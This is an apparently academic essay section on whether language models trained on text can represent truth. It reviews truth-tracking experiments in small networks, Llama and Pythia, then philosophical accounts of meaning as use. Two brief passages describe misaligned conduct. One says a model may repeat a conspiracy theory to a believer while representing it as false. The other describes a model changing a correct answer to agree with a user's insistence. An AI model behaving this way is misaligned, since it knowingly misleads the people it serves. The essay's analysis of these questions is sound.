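To test whether clustering alone is enough, Ravfogel and colleagues generated texts of four tokens each: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute. An example is "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". Each subject has one correct attribute. With probability ρ, both attributes in a text are correct. Otherwise, both are random. A single yes-or-no variable, the truth bit, therefore determines which of the two cases applies to a text.

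How much does it help to know this bit when predicting the last token? Let *n* be the number of possible attributes, and suppose that the network has memorised all the correct ones. If it knows that the text is true, its loss on the last token is zero. If it knows that the text is random, the best it can do is spread its probability evenly, for a loss of log *n*. Its average loss is then (1 − ρ) log *n*. A network that does not use the bit has to give the correct attribute a probability of about ρ in every text and share out the rest. As *n* grows, the difference in loss between the two approaches the entropy of the bit itself:

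$$L_{\text{without bit}}-L_{\text{with bit}}\;\to\;H_2(\rho)=-\rho\log\rho-(1-\rho)\log(1-\rho)$$

The reduction in loss, using natural logarithms, is 0.69 when half of the texts are true, 0.50 when 80% are, and 0.056 when 99% are. Tracking truth therefore improves a network's predictions most when true and false texts are equally common, and not at all when the corpus contains no falsehoods.

This setting also shows how a network could start tracking truth. The network first memorises Paris as the capital of France. When it then processes a text that begins with France and Rome, the mismatch shows that the text is one of the random ones. The network tracks truth here by comparing the text with its own prediction.

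The training runs went in that order. In the main experiment, a single-layer network was trained on a set of texts, 99% of which were true. It memorised the correct attributes within 1,000 batches. It then gave the correct second attribute a probability close to 1 even when the first attribute was wrong. A linear classifier could separate true texts from false ones by the network's activations only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. This change was abrupt, and at about the same time the network stopped predicting a correct attribute after a wrong one.

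The delay makes sense because the network cannot detect a mismatch before it has memorised the facts, and detecting one improves its predictions in only one text in a hundred. When Ravfogel and colleagues made false texts rarer, the encoding appeared later, but it still appeared when one text in a thousand was false. When no texts were false, it did not appear in networks that had to learn all their parameters, including those that control attention. Memorisation also came before the encoding when the researchers trained small transformers on pairs of English sentences that were either both true or both false.

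### How normalisation separates true from false

Ravfogel and colleagues worked out how a simplified version of the network makes this comparison. For each subject, the network adds a vector for the attribute it has memorised and subtracts one for the subject. For each attribute, it adds a vector for the matching subject and subtracts one for the attribute. When a text pairs France with Paris, the two contributions cancel, because France adds Paris and subtracts France, while Paris adds France and subtracts Paris. When a text pairs France with Tokyo, the network adds Paris and Japan and subtracts France and Tokyo, so nothing cancels.

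A false pair therefore leaves a longer vector than a true pair does. But a linear classifier can't detect length alone, because it only computes a fixed weighted sum of the vector's components. For example, the vectors for the true pairs France–Paris and Japan–Tokyo add up to the same total as the vectors for the false pairs France–Tokyo and Japan–Paris, so no weighted sum can give both true pairs a higher score than both false ones.

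Normalisation, a standard step in which the network rescales each vector to a fixed length, changes this. Every vector in the simplified network also has a component that marks its position in the text, and this component starts out the same for true and false pairs. Because the vector for a false pair is longer, normalisation shrinks its position component more. If all the weights in the construction equal 1, the normalised position component is about 0.71 for true pairs and 0.58 for false ones, so a cut-off between those values separates the two classes perfectly.

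The same rescaling changes the prediction. After a true pair, the vector is shorter, so normalisation leaves the scores for the next attribute relatively large, and the network gives a high probability to the attribute it has memorised. After a false pair, the scores are closer together, so the probabilities are more evenly spread. In the trained one-layer network, as in the theory, true and false texts became linearly separable only after normalisation.

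### Signs of the same behaviour in pretrained models

Ravfogel and colleagues tested the hypothesis on Llama 3 8B, a large model whose training text nobody had chosen to fit it. They gave the model true or false sentences about which language a person speaks, then measured the probability it assigned to the right answer in a final sentence of the same kind. After two false sentences, that probability was about 4.55 times lower than after true ones.

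The hypothesis predicts such a drop, but so does a simpler explanation. Two sentences that give people the wrong language may act as worked examples of a task, which is to name wrong languages. The model could then continue the pattern without estimating whether the author is reliable. The test would better separate the two explanations if the false sentences were about unrelated subjects, such as chemistry or sport, because the model would have less of a pattern to copy.

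Ravfogel and colleagues also altered the model's activations while it read a new text, adding three times the difference between the average eleventh-layer activations for true and false sentences. This tended to raise the probability of the right answer, even after false sentences. The difference between true and false therefore affects the model's output, as well as being detectable by an outside classifier.

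Ravfogel and colleagues also tested when the effect arises, using copies of Pythia-6.9B that its developers, EleutherAI, saved at many points in training and released. They gave these copies a final statement after several true or several false ones. By step 3,000 the model could complete 24% of the facts correctly and was already less certain after false statements than after true ones. By step 80,000 it could complete 82%, and its recall rose only slightly after that, but the gap in certainty kept widening. This resembles the slow second phase in the small networks, although in Pythia the gap began to open long before the model had finished memorising. The separation in Pythia built up gradually over many layers, and the researchers found no sign that normalisation produced it. They present their mechanism as one way a truth encoding can arise, and expect large models to use others as well.

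### Continuing falsehood with falsehood

In these experiments, a model that tracks truth sometimes says fewer true things. The one-layer network gave correct attributes after wrong ones while it was only memorising, and stopped once it had learned to tell true texts from false ones. In the reliability calculation, a predictor that ignored the author's first claim would give the next claim a 0.65 chance of being true, even if the first was wrong. The better predictor, which takes the first claim into account, lowers that to 0.47.

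The training penalty favours this behaviour because an author who has been wrong once is more likely to be wrong again. A network that used its truth bit to correct such authors would predict them badly. So on this view, a model can track truth and still imitate falsehoods, and it may repeat a conspiracy theory to a conspiracy theorist partly because it represents the theory as false. The steering result suggests that developers could use the same internal distinction for a different purpose.

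### Truth or agreement with the majority

In the four-token world, each subject's correct attribute is also its most frequent one, and Ravfogel and colleagues explicitly identify truth with frequency. A bit that recorded only whether a text agrees with the majority would have reduced the loss by exactly as much. Ravfogel and colleagues also describe the notion of truth that earlier studies found in large models as "consistency with the majority of examples in the training data". Joshi and colleagues similarly define truthful text as text consistent with facts on which most experts in a field agree.

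A network that compares each claim with the most common answer to the same question will mark claim A, that the Earth is nearer the Sun in summer, as true, because 72 of the hundred documents contain it. But the network could instead judge authors by their record on all questions, and expect each author to say what others with a similar record say. It would then associate claim B with accuracy, because the authors who give it are usually right about other things. In the invented corpus, judging authors by their record lowers the loss more, as the rise from 0.28 to 0.70 after three correct claims indicates. Such a network would have a signal that favours the truth on a question where most documents are wrong. The four-token world cannot show whether networks learn to do this, because no subject there has a correct attribute that is rare.

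Such a signal would still be only as reliable as the authors it was learned from. For much of the early twentieth century, most geologists who wrote accurately about minerals and fossils rejected continental drift. A network that learned from their books which claims tend to accompany accurate ones would have learned to include the rejection of drift. To do better, it would have had to use the same books' reports of matching coastlines and fossils on either side of the Atlantic.

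## The view that meaning is use, and how much of use a text records

Asking whether a model's text is true assumes that the text means something. On a common account, words get their meaning by standing for things in the world. If so, a network that has processed only text has the words but not the things they stand for. Another view is that a word's meaning is its use, which a corpus records. How much of the meaning a corpus contains then depends on what "use" includes.

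### Use as an activity

The best-known statement of the view is in section 43 of Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Wittgenstein writes there that for a large class of cases, "though not for all", the meaning of a word is its use in the language. People often leave out the qualification when they quote the passage. He adds that we sometimes explain the meaning of a name by pointing to its bearer, which is a use that a text does not record.

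His examples of use involve more than words. In section 2 he imagines a language with only the words "block", "pillar", "slab" and "beam". A builder calls out a word, and his assistant brings the stone he has learned to bring at that call. Molino and Tagliabue (2023) quote this example in *Wittgenstein's influence on artificial intelligence* to show that even a very simple "language game" (Wittgenstein's term for a practice that combines words and actions) depends on activity outside language.

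A written record of the builders' calls would omit the carrying of stones, which is what makes "slab" a request for a slab. A model trained on thousands of such records might learn that builders call for beams after pillars. But if other builders swapped the words "slab" and "pillar", and also swapped the order in which they used the two kinds of stone, their records would look the same. Real corpora are much richer, because people also write about what they do with stones.

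### The company a word keeps

In the 1950s, linguists worked with a narrower notion of use. Zellig Harris argued in 1954 that patterns of co-occurrence between sentences could serve as data for a theory of meaning. J. R. Firth wrote in 1957, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps". Their work led to the distributional hypothesis, which holds that expressions are similar in meaning to the degree that they occur in similar linguistic contexts. Molino and Tagliabue explain that programs such as word2vec (2013) apply this hypothesis by learning a list of numbers for each word from the words around it.

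In *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, Durt separates the two notions of use by distinguishing context from co-text. The co-text of a word is the text around it. Its context also includes the situation, the speaker's purpose and the shared life in which people talk. "This is a very insightful paper" can be praise or sarcasm, and the difference may lie entirely outside the text. The distributional hypothesis is based only on co-text, whereas Wittgenstein's notion of use includes the whole context.

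Comparing the contexts in which words appear also fails to capture contradiction. "Hot" and "cold" both occur with "weather", "water" and "January", so this comparison tends to place them close together. But someone who doesn't know that they exclude each other has not learned what either word means. Representing a disagreement requires relations between whole claims as well as similarities between words.

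### What follows from a claim and what it excludes

The philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom developed a version of meaning as use that starts from these relations. On their view, a claim gets its meaning from its role in reasoning, called its inferential role. Understanding a claim means knowing what follows from it, what supports it and what it excludes. Brandom contrasts a person with a parrot that squawks "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be reliable, but it doesn't know that red things are coloured or that they aren't green.

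The two explanations of the seasons have different inferential roles:

| | Claim A: summer is warmer because the Earth is nearer the Sun | Claim B: summer is warmer because the Earth's axis is tilted |
|---|---|---|
| What follows | Both hemispheres have summer at once | The hemispheres have opposite seasons |
| What would support it | A closest approach to the Sun in the warm months everywhere | A higher midday Sun and longer days in summer |
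| What it excludes | A hot January in Australia during a cold one in Canada | A summer that covers the whole planet |

Brandom explains contradiction in terms of commitment and entitlement. A person who asserts a claim commits herself to what follows from it, and is entitled to it only if she can justify it. Two claims are incompatible if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. What a claim contradicts is therefore part of its meaning. Someone who accepted each explanation of the seasons as complete, and saw no conflict, would not have understood them.

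On this account, disagreement makes a corpus a better record of meaning. When forum users argue about what causes the seasons, they show which observations count against which explanation. A corpus in which everyone only stated the right answer would contain less of this reasoning.

### Conceptual role without reference

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that models have probably learned some of these relations. They call the way a concept relates to other concepts its conceptual role. Their main example is the postage stamp. A country could make its stamps from glass, or make them too small to see, and they would still be stamps, because a stamp is roughly something that people pay for and attach to a letter to get it delivered. Knowing how stamps relate to payment, letters and delivery lets people apply the word to kinds of stamps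 that nobody has yet made. Other meaningful words, such as "justice", don't refer to any object.

They think text can reveal these relations because human concepts produced it, just as one can build a theory of gravity from measurements of the Moon's movement because gravity produced that movement. They describe text as a low-dimensional projection of how people use concepts, and cite a mathematical result that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a system with many dimensions from a record of just one. That result shows only that a limited record can be enough. They acknowledge that whether text is enough is an empirical question, and cite partial successes, including a text-trained model that recovered key features of the geometry of colour. They treat reference as one optional part of a word's conceptual role.

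Søgaard (2025) argues in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* that most models are too small to memorise more than a fraction of their training text, so they need some other way to predict missing words. Learning that anyone who buys a car buys a vehicle, for example, helps them do this. Søgaard calls this inferential semantics, as opposed to referential semantics, which connects words to things. He suspects that even those who call language models "all syntax" would accept, if pressed, that the models have inferential semantics.

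### Reading entailment off probabilities

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) made part of this case mathematically precise in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*. They proved that, given certain assumptions about speakers, a perfect model's probabilities are enough to determine which sentences entail which. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every possible situation where the first is.

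The simplest version assumes that speakers choose at random among the sentences they believe. Suppose that half of all speakers own one cat and half own two, that the only available sentences are "I have a cat" and "I have two cats", and that each text contains two sentences. One-cat owners can only say "I have a cat" twice. Two-cat owners produce each of the four possible pairs equally often. The pair "two cats, a cat" therefore makes up 12.5% of texts, the same share as "two cats, two cats". This equality shows that having two cats entails having a cat. Having a cat does not entail having two, because "a cat, two cats" makes up 12.5% of texts while "a cat, a cat" makes up 62.5%.

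Real speakers seldom repeat themselves like this. The main theorem instead assumes speakers who follow the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of conversation, balancing the information they give against the effort of giving it. Their listeners absorb everything they hear, so a sentence that follows from an earlier one adds no information and costs effort. Let *p(xy)* be the probability that a text starts with sentence *x* and then *y*, and *p(x$)* the probability that it consists of *x* alone. Then *x* entails *y* exactly when

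$$\frac{p(xy)}{p(x\$)}=\frac{p(yy)}{p(y\$)}$$

The left-hand side measures how willing speakers are to add *y* after *x* rather than stop, and the right-hand side measures how willing they are to repeat *y* rather than stop. If *x* entails *y*, adding *y* is just as pointless as repeating it. For example, if speakers stop after "I have a cat" a thousand times as often as they repeat it, they should also stop after "I have two cats" a thousand times as often as they add "I have a cat". They would be more willing to add "One is orange" because it is new information.

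The theorem requires speakers to say what they believe, whether or not it is true, so it works equally well on a corpus written by people who are often wrong. It also assumes that every possible state of belief has some chance of appearing among the speakers. Without that assumption, if everyone who believed *x* happened to believe *y*, the test would wrongly count *x* as entailing *y*.

The amount of data the test requires is a serious problem. Merrill and colleagues estimate that detecting entailments between four-word sentences by counting sentences in a corpus would take about 10 billion sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data. Ten-word sentences would take about ten million times as much. A model can estimate the probabilities of sentences it has never seen, but the test depends on the probability of saying the same sentence twice. Such repetition is so rare that training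 does little to make a model estimate its probability well. The test worked better than chance on an artificial language with seven utterances.

### The reversed pattern in real text

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on real sentences with models ranging from GPT-2 to the largest Llama 2. On four broad collections of sentence pairs, the scores distinguished entailment from non-entailment better than chance, but in the wrong direction. The theory predicts that speakers will avoid a sentence that follows from what they have just said, whereas the models tended to give such sentences a higher probability than sentences that did not follow. The reversal was generally clearer in models that were better at predicting text. Sentences built on "and" or "or" were an exception and followed the original theory.

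This is probably because people are more redundant than the theory assumes. The researchers took runs of six sentences from several kinds of text and looked for those in which the first five entailed the sixth. After they removed mistakes by hand, such runs made up between 0.24% of the total (in Wikipedia) and 1.88% (in a collection of news articles). If speakers avoided redundancy, the researchers would expect at most a few in 100,000. They tentatively attribute this redundancy to explanations. For example, an author might write that distance cannot cause the seasons, give the reasons, and then conclude that something else must be responsible, repeating herself to persuade the reader.

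The result supports the claim that models' probabilities reflect relations of meaning, but weakens the original account of how. A researcher relying on the theory alone would have read most of the scores backwards, which became clear only with labelled examples. Shared vocabulary is another possible cause of the result, because a sentence that follows logically from another often repeats some of its words, and that repetition alone could raise its probability. The study compares the test with a baseline that uses sentence length, but this doesn't account for shared words.

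### The octopus and the coconut

The best-known argument against learning meaning from text is a thought experiment in Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). An octopus taps an undersea cable and listens to two people on land exchanging messages. It learns to predict the messages so well that it can use the words correctly. But its skill with the word "coconut" would not help it pick a coconut out of a group of objects. Bender and Koller conclude that training on linguistic form alone cannot, even in principle, teach meaning.

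Piantadosi and Hill reply that this shows only a gap in the octopus's knowledge, of a kind that people have too. Before chemists discovered that water is H₂O, nobody could have identified it by its composition, but the word "water" still had meaning. Mandelkern and Linzen argue, in a paper summarised in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), that a speaker can refer to things she has never encountered, such as the Andromeda galaxy, because she belongs to a community in which their names have a history of use. Models trained on that community's text may be able to refer to the same things. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, about half of the researchers in the field surveyed in 2022 agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

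The octopus could handle conflicting claims better than the coconut example suggests. If one message says that the coconuts ran out on Monday, and another says that the same people picked one from the same tree on Tuesday, an octopus that had learned how people use "ran out" may be able to recognise the conflict. It would have no way to check which message is true, because it could not go ashore and count the coconuts.

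*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021), by Merrill and three colleagues, gives a mathematical argument against learning meaning from text. As Cheng and Cotterell (2026) describe it in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, the paper shows that in some languages no learner can work out from text which expressions refer to the same thing, even with unlimited data and an outside source of hints about meaning. The difficulty arises in languages where what an expression refers to depends on context, as it does with "she" and "here". But this is a worst-case result, which doesn't rule out success in particular cases. Similarly, programmers can often establish that two particular programs do the same thing, even though no program can decide this for every pair.

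### Meaning and intention

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, give a different reason to doubt that models produce meaningful text. They argue that a speaker's intention settles what her words mean. Suppose Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window and means the animal, but everyone else can see a cricket bat there. Most people would judge that she said something false, even though her listeners took her to mean the cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that language models have no such intentions, so nothing settles what their words mean.

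One of their reasons is that a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about, but this is true only where the text enters the network. Later layers combine each word with the words around it, so "bat" has different activations in a sentence about caves than in one about cricket. This removes one argument that the model could not have anything like an intention, though it doesn't give the model one.

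Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a stronger reply to the appeal to conceptual role. Suppose that "and" gets its meaning from rules that let us infer a conjunction from two claims, and either claim from the conjunction. Some electrical circuits have the same structure, with a lamp that lights only when two switches are on, but this doesn't give the circuit any meaning. They conclude that following the rules gives "and" its meaning only if the items it joins already express claims that can be true or false.

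This is a good reason to deny that structure alone determines what a model's sentences are about. It is a weaker objection to the idea that a model can represent conflict, because whether two states of a circuit can occur together does not depend on what they stand for. But having two states that exclude each other amounts to recognising a contradiction only if the states represent claims.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also accept that readers give the outputs meaning and can often gain knowledge from them. So even if they are right, one can still ask whether the text a model assigns a higher probability is true as people would read it.

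### What the words leave out

Durt agrees that models don't understand language, but thinks that co-text can make up for much of the missing context. People write for reasons and in particular situations, so the patterns in a corpus reflect some of those reasons and situations. But he goes too far in holding that sensors would make no fundamental difference because their signals would only be more co-text. A thermometer's signal depends on the temperature, regardless of what anyone has written about it.

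*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) makes the related point that even an inferential account of meaning requires some interaction with the world. Sellars's account includes moves into language, such as saying "It's hot" on touching a stove, and moves out of it, such as pulling your hand away. A corpus mostly records the moves within language that come between these.

Cheng and Cotterell put a number on what words leave out. Let *M* be what a speaker intends to convey, *U* the words she uses and *C* the context. The uncertainty about her meaning that remains after hearing only the words has two parts:

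$$H(M\mid U)=H(M\mid U,C)+I(M;C\mid U)$$

Part of the uncertainty about what a sentence means would remain even if one knew the context, and the context would clear up the rest. If a sentence is equally likely to mean either of two things, nobody who has only the sentence can be right more than half the time, however much text they have studied. Cheng and Cotterell tested this on Chinese television subtitles, where speakers often drop pronouns, so a line like "Have chewing gum?" may not show who is supposed to have the gum. They calculated that no system could recover the right pronoun from the line alone in more than about 93% of cases. The models they tested did little better than a simple rule that was right 85% of the time.

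The title of their paper suggests a broader limit than the result establishes. They define context to include the earlier conversation, but they gave the models only single lines. A language model usually has the preceding text, which can contain much of what a single line leaves out. The result shows a limit on what anyone can recover from an isolated utterance, but it doesn't show how much one can learn about a language from a corpus.

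Missing context does matter for recognising conflicts, though. "January is the hottest month" and "January is the coldest month" can both be true if the first author lives in Sydney and the second in Toronto. If neither text mentions a place, a model may treat the sentences as contradictory.

### What it costs to accept a claim

If the view is right, and text carries enough of people's reasoning for a model to learn it, the model may grasp that claims A and B are incompatible as explanations of the seasons, and what each would commit a speaker to. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that models themselves undertake no commitments, because that would require taking part in a practice in which others can challenge them and hold them to account. But a model could understand a commitment without undertaking it, just as a person can know what a contract requires without signing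 it.

Such a model could work out that anyone who accepts A has to explain away the reports of January heat in Australia. A community's shared use of words might or might not also determine which claim is true, but the incompatibility of A and B alone cannot, because each rules out the other. A speaker who understood both claims perfectly could still accept A and reject the weather reports.

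## Whether shared use can settle which of two contradictory claims is true

A forum user says that summer is warmer because the Earth is nearer the Sun, while a textbook author says that it is warmer because the Earth's axis is tilted. They can disagree about the Earth only because they agree on what their words mean. If the forum user used "summer" to mean the weeks around the Earth's closest approach to the Sun, whatever the weather, then "the Earth is nearer the Sun in summer" would be true by definition, and the textbook author would have no reason to deny it.

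This suggests an argument against looking to the use of words to find out who is right:

1. Two speakers contradict each other only if one denies what the other affirms, so they must mean the same by their words.
2. If meaning is use, they mean the same because they share a use of those words.
3. The speaker who is right and the speaker who is wrong both have that shared use.
4. Something that both speakers have cannot by itself show which of them is right.

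A language model that had learned only the shared use would therefore need something else to choose between the two claims.

The argument has exceptions. Someone who sincerely says that some bachelors are married has probably misunderstood "bachelor", and so doesn't use the word the same way as people who disagree. Two people who both use "+" for addition can disagree about 68 + 57 because one forgot to carry, but the rule they share still determines that the answer is 125. The argument works best for claims like the two about the seasons, where the rules for the words don't determine which is true.

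The answer also depends on what "use" covers. In a narrow sense, the use of a word is the set of standards by which people apply it. On a planet with no tilt and a very elongated orbit, distance would cause the seasons. People there could apply "summer" and "nearer" by our standards, and claim A (distance) would be true of their planet, so those standards cannot settle which claim is true. In a broad sense, use is everything people say, including what they say about the weather. People on that planet would report that both hemispheres have summer at once, and we don't. A corpus records use in the broad sense, so it can contain evidence that the standards alone do not supply.

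### Agreement in language and agreement in opinion

In section 241 of *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein imagines a critic asking whether he is saying that human agreement decides what is true and false. He replies, "It is what human beings say that is true and false", and adds that people agree in the language they use. He calls this agreement in form of life, not in opinions.

Section 242 blurs this distinction. Wittgenstein writes that communication requires agreement in judgments as well as in definitions. He compares this to measurement. Describing a method of measuring is different from stating a result, but the method only counts as measuring if its results are fairly constant. If people applied a method to the same table and got 120 centimetres, then 90, then 300, they would not be measuring its length.

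So people must agree on many results before they can disagree about one, but their agreement does not make any particular result correct. If every tape measure in a town had shrunk, everyone there might agree that the table was 122 centimetres long. They would all be wrong by a standard they accept, and could discover this by comparing their tapes with one from elsewhere.

Later in the book, Wittgenstein says that "Human beings believe that twice two is four" and "Twice two is four" have entirely different uses. An opinion poll could support the first, but it would not help prove the second. The same distinction applies to a text predictor. The 72 documents out of a hundred that contain claim A are good evidence that most authors accept it, but they don't prove that it is true.

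The same passage also suggests a limit on how wrong a majority can be. Wittgenstein asks what it would be like for everybody to believe that twice two is five, and suggests that such people might have a different calculus. He argues that false moves can exist only as exceptions, because if they became the rule, people would no longer be playing the game in which those moves were false. It is therefore hard to describe a community that means what we mean by "two" and "five" but nearly always gets the simplest sums wrong. This limit does not apply to claims about what causes the seasons. Forum users who accept claim A still use "summer", "warm" and "near" correctly almost all the time, and they could all be wrong about the cause without changing what those words mean.

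### Plus, quus and the mistakes in what people say

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) contains the best-known argument against the view that the correct use of a word is just the use people are disposed to make of it. Someone could hold this view even if truth is not a matter of what people agree on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) calls the book the most widely discussed commentary on Wittgenstein's remarks about rules, though Kripke said that Wittgenstein might not have approved of the way the book puts the argument.

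Imagine someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5, because in the past she used "plus" to mean a different function, which Kripke calls quus:

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x+y & \text{if } x, y < 57\\ 5 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

All of her earlier answers fit both functions. The sceptic accepts that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, and that her memory is sound. He asks what fact about her makes it true that she meant plus. Verheggen points out in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40* that the same problem arises for every other expression in the language.

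One answer is that she meant plus because she was disposed to say 125 if asked. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* sets out three objections. The first is that her dispositions are finite. Some numbers are too long for her to add in a lifetime, so her dispositions also fit a function that differs from addition only for those numbers. Meaning plus, however, has infinitely many consequences for how she ought to use the sign. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, calls this its "infinitary character".

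Second, people are disposed to make mistakes. Henry Jackman begins his summary of Kripke's case with this objection. Suppose someone regularly answers 10 to 6 + 5, 11 to 6 + 6 and 12 to 6 + 7. If she means whatever function her answers fit, then she means some function other than addition and is right every time, even though we want to say that she means addition and gets it wrong.

The third objection generalises the second. If she means plus, she *ought* to say 125 even on a day when she would say something else, but a disposition is only a fact about what she will say.

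Defenders of the dispositional view reply that only answers given under ideal conditions count. Kripke asks what these conditions are. If they include a much larger brain and a much longer life, nobody knows what the speaker would say, and she might go mad. If they are the conditions under which she carries out her intention to add, the account assumes what it was meant to explain.

Kripke objected to a theory about speakers, so applying his objection to a text predictor goes beyond what he proposed. Suppose a hundred documents give an answer to 68 + 57, and 60 of them say 115 because the writer forgot to carry, while the other 40 say 125. A predictor that matches these frequencies gives 115 a probability of 0.60 and 125 a probability of 0.40, which accurately estimates what such writers put down. But if the correct answer were by definition the most probable one, 115 would be correct. There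 would also be no difference between people who add carelessly and people who follow, without error, a rule that gives 115.

A developer could improve the result by making the prompt look like a mathematics textbook, but this raises the problem of ideal conditions again. To know that textbook authors are the right people to imitate, the developer needs some other standard for who adds correctly.

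Kripke's discussion of machines applies more directly to language models. A calculator's gears can slip or melt, but whether an output is a malfunction depends on what the designer meant the machine to do, not on the machine alone. Developers train a base model to predict text, and by that standard a model that gives 115 a probability of 0.60 is working correctly.

The objection refutes only the idea that truth consists in being the expected continuation. A model's predictions or internal states could still be a good guide to the truth, just as a thermometer reading can be a good guide to the temperature without defining it.

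Kripke's own solution gives the community a larger part. On his account, others may say that a speaker means addition by "plus" if her answers agree with theirs in enough cases. Kripke explicitly warns against reading this as deciding sums by majority vote. Agreement justifies a claim about what she means, but whether 125 is the sum of 68 and 57 is still a question of arithmetic.

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, cite Brandom's complaint that accounts based on dispositions may leave no room for the difference between what people do and what is correct. They suggest that network components that copy or suppress earlier tokens may help explain how a model could follow norms without this problem. It is hard to see how, since a component that makes a token less likely only adds another disposition to the model.

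### Theories of use that leave truth to the facts

Some philosophers who explain meaning by use can accept the four-step argument, because they never claimed that use settles what is true. Paul Horwich is the clearest example. In *Meaning* (1998), he argues that a word gets its meaning from one basic pattern in its use, the one that best explains the rest. For "red", this is roughly the tendency to accept "that is red" when looking at something clearly red. Other uses result from the basic pattern combined with factors such as bad light, haste and false beliefs. A word's use therefore includes mistakes that don't help give it its meaning. For example, forum users who understand "near" and "warm" in the ordinary way might accept claim A because they wrongly think the Earth gets warmer in summer by moving closer to the Sun, as a person does by stepping closer to a fire.

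Horwich combines this with a minimal account of truth, on which there is nothing more to the notion of truth than equivalences such as "claim B is true if and only if the tilt of the Earth's axis makes summer warmer". Wittgenstein makes a similar remark in section 136, which *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* describes as a "disappearance theory of truth". Once use has settled what claim B means, we still need astronomy to settle whether it is true.

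Critics doubt that Horwich can say which pattern is basic without already knowing which answers are correct. He replies that the basic pattern is the one that explains the rest, as in any science. People's sums are easier to explain as addition with occasional forgetting to carry than as a rule of their own with thousands of exceptions. If so, it could also be efficient for a network to learn the rule for addition separately from the habit of forgetting, though it would still need both to predict the hundred documents.

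Brandom draws a similar distinction between normative attitudes, or what people treat as correct, and normative statuses, or what is correct. According to Arai and Tsugawa, this is how he answers the charge that his theory is relativist. For example, "distance alone causes the seasons" contradicts "the tilt causes the seasons" but not "everyone accepts that the tilt causes the seasons", since everyone might be mistaken. A community that draws different conclusions from the claim about the tilt and the claim that everyone accepts it already distinguishes truth from consensus in its practice.

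In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Brandom also rejects theories that make the community as a whole the final authority on what is correct, because the community could then never be wrong. He argues that each speaker keeps track of what others are committed to and compares it with what she herself takes to be true. This guarantees a difference between being right and seeming right to everyone, but it doesn't settle whether claim A is right.

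### Correction as a use that text records

A better reply to the four-step argument is that people use language to correct each other, often in writing. Suppose a forum user asks why January is hot in Sydney if distance from the sun causes summer, and another replies, "Good point, I was wrong." A model trained on many such exchanges could learn that a counterexample is a reason to withdraw a claim. By standards the forum users accept, they should give up claim A, even though most of them have never met the objection. Most people can therefore assert a claim that their shared practice does not support.

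The reply is partly right. The four-step argument shows that shared standards alone cannot settle the question, but a corpus also contains the reports they apply to. Here the standards and reports together are enough to reject claim A. The reports are in the corpus because people in Sydney were hot in January, so the facts about the weather still settle the question, and the shared standards make those facts count against A.

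A model would also have to distinguish good corrections from bad ones. In 1633, Galileo formally retracted the claim that the Earth moves, under threat from the Inquisition. A predictor that treated every retraction as a sign of error would wrongly count this one as evidence against the Earth's motion. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, argues that models already take part in language because they adjust to correction and challenge. But adjusting to a challenge is good evidence of tracking truth only if the challenge is sound. If a user insists that distance from the Sun causes the seasons and the model changes its answer to agree, the answer becomes less accurate.

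The conference abstract *Large Language Models and the Philosophy of Language Games* calls for dialogue between people and models that includes ways of resolving misunderstandings. This is worthwhile, but it only removes apparent disagreements that arise because people use words differently. It would not settle the disagreement between the forum user and the textbook author, who already understand each other.

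### Why most of what people believe may have to be true

Donald Davidson gives a reason to expect that a corpus is right about most things. Someone interpreting an unknown language has to work out what its speakers mean and what they believe at the same time. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he imagines a companion who sees a ketch sail past and calls it a handsome yawl. Both boats have two masts, but the rear mast is in a different position on each. The companion's remark alone doesn't show whether he has misjudged the position of the mast or uses "yawl" for what others call a ketch.

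According to Davidson's principle of charity, an interpreter has to assume that a speaker is mostly right, by her own standards, about the things around him. Otherwise she could explain any remark by attributing stranger beliefs to the speaker, and would never find out what his words mean. Davidson thinks the assumption is also true, because what a belief is about depends partly on what usually causes it, so a person's beliefs cannot all be false. In *Thought and Talk* (1975), he asks how sure we can be that some ancient people believed the Earth to be flat. If they shared too few of our other beliefs about the Earth, it becomes unclear whether they had any belief about the Earth.

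If Davidson is right, the people who wrote the corpus must hold mostly true beliefs, but we can infer little from this about any one claim. A forum user with a thousand beliefs about heat, calendars and the Sun can be wrong about the cause of the seasons and right about the other 999. The principle also gives no reason to favour the majority's answer to this question, since it applies equally to writers who accept A and writers who accept B.

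Davidson's *A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge* (1983) gives some support to choosing between the claims by how well they fit with other beliefs. He argues that if most beliefs are true, there is a presumption in favour of a belief that fits with most of the others. Claim B fits the weather reports and the almanacs, so a model that compared each claim with the rest of its corpus would have a better basis for preferring B than one that only counted how many documents contain it. This advantage would come from the people who wrote the corpus, whose beliefs depend on their contact with the things they write about.

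### Truth as what people could warrant

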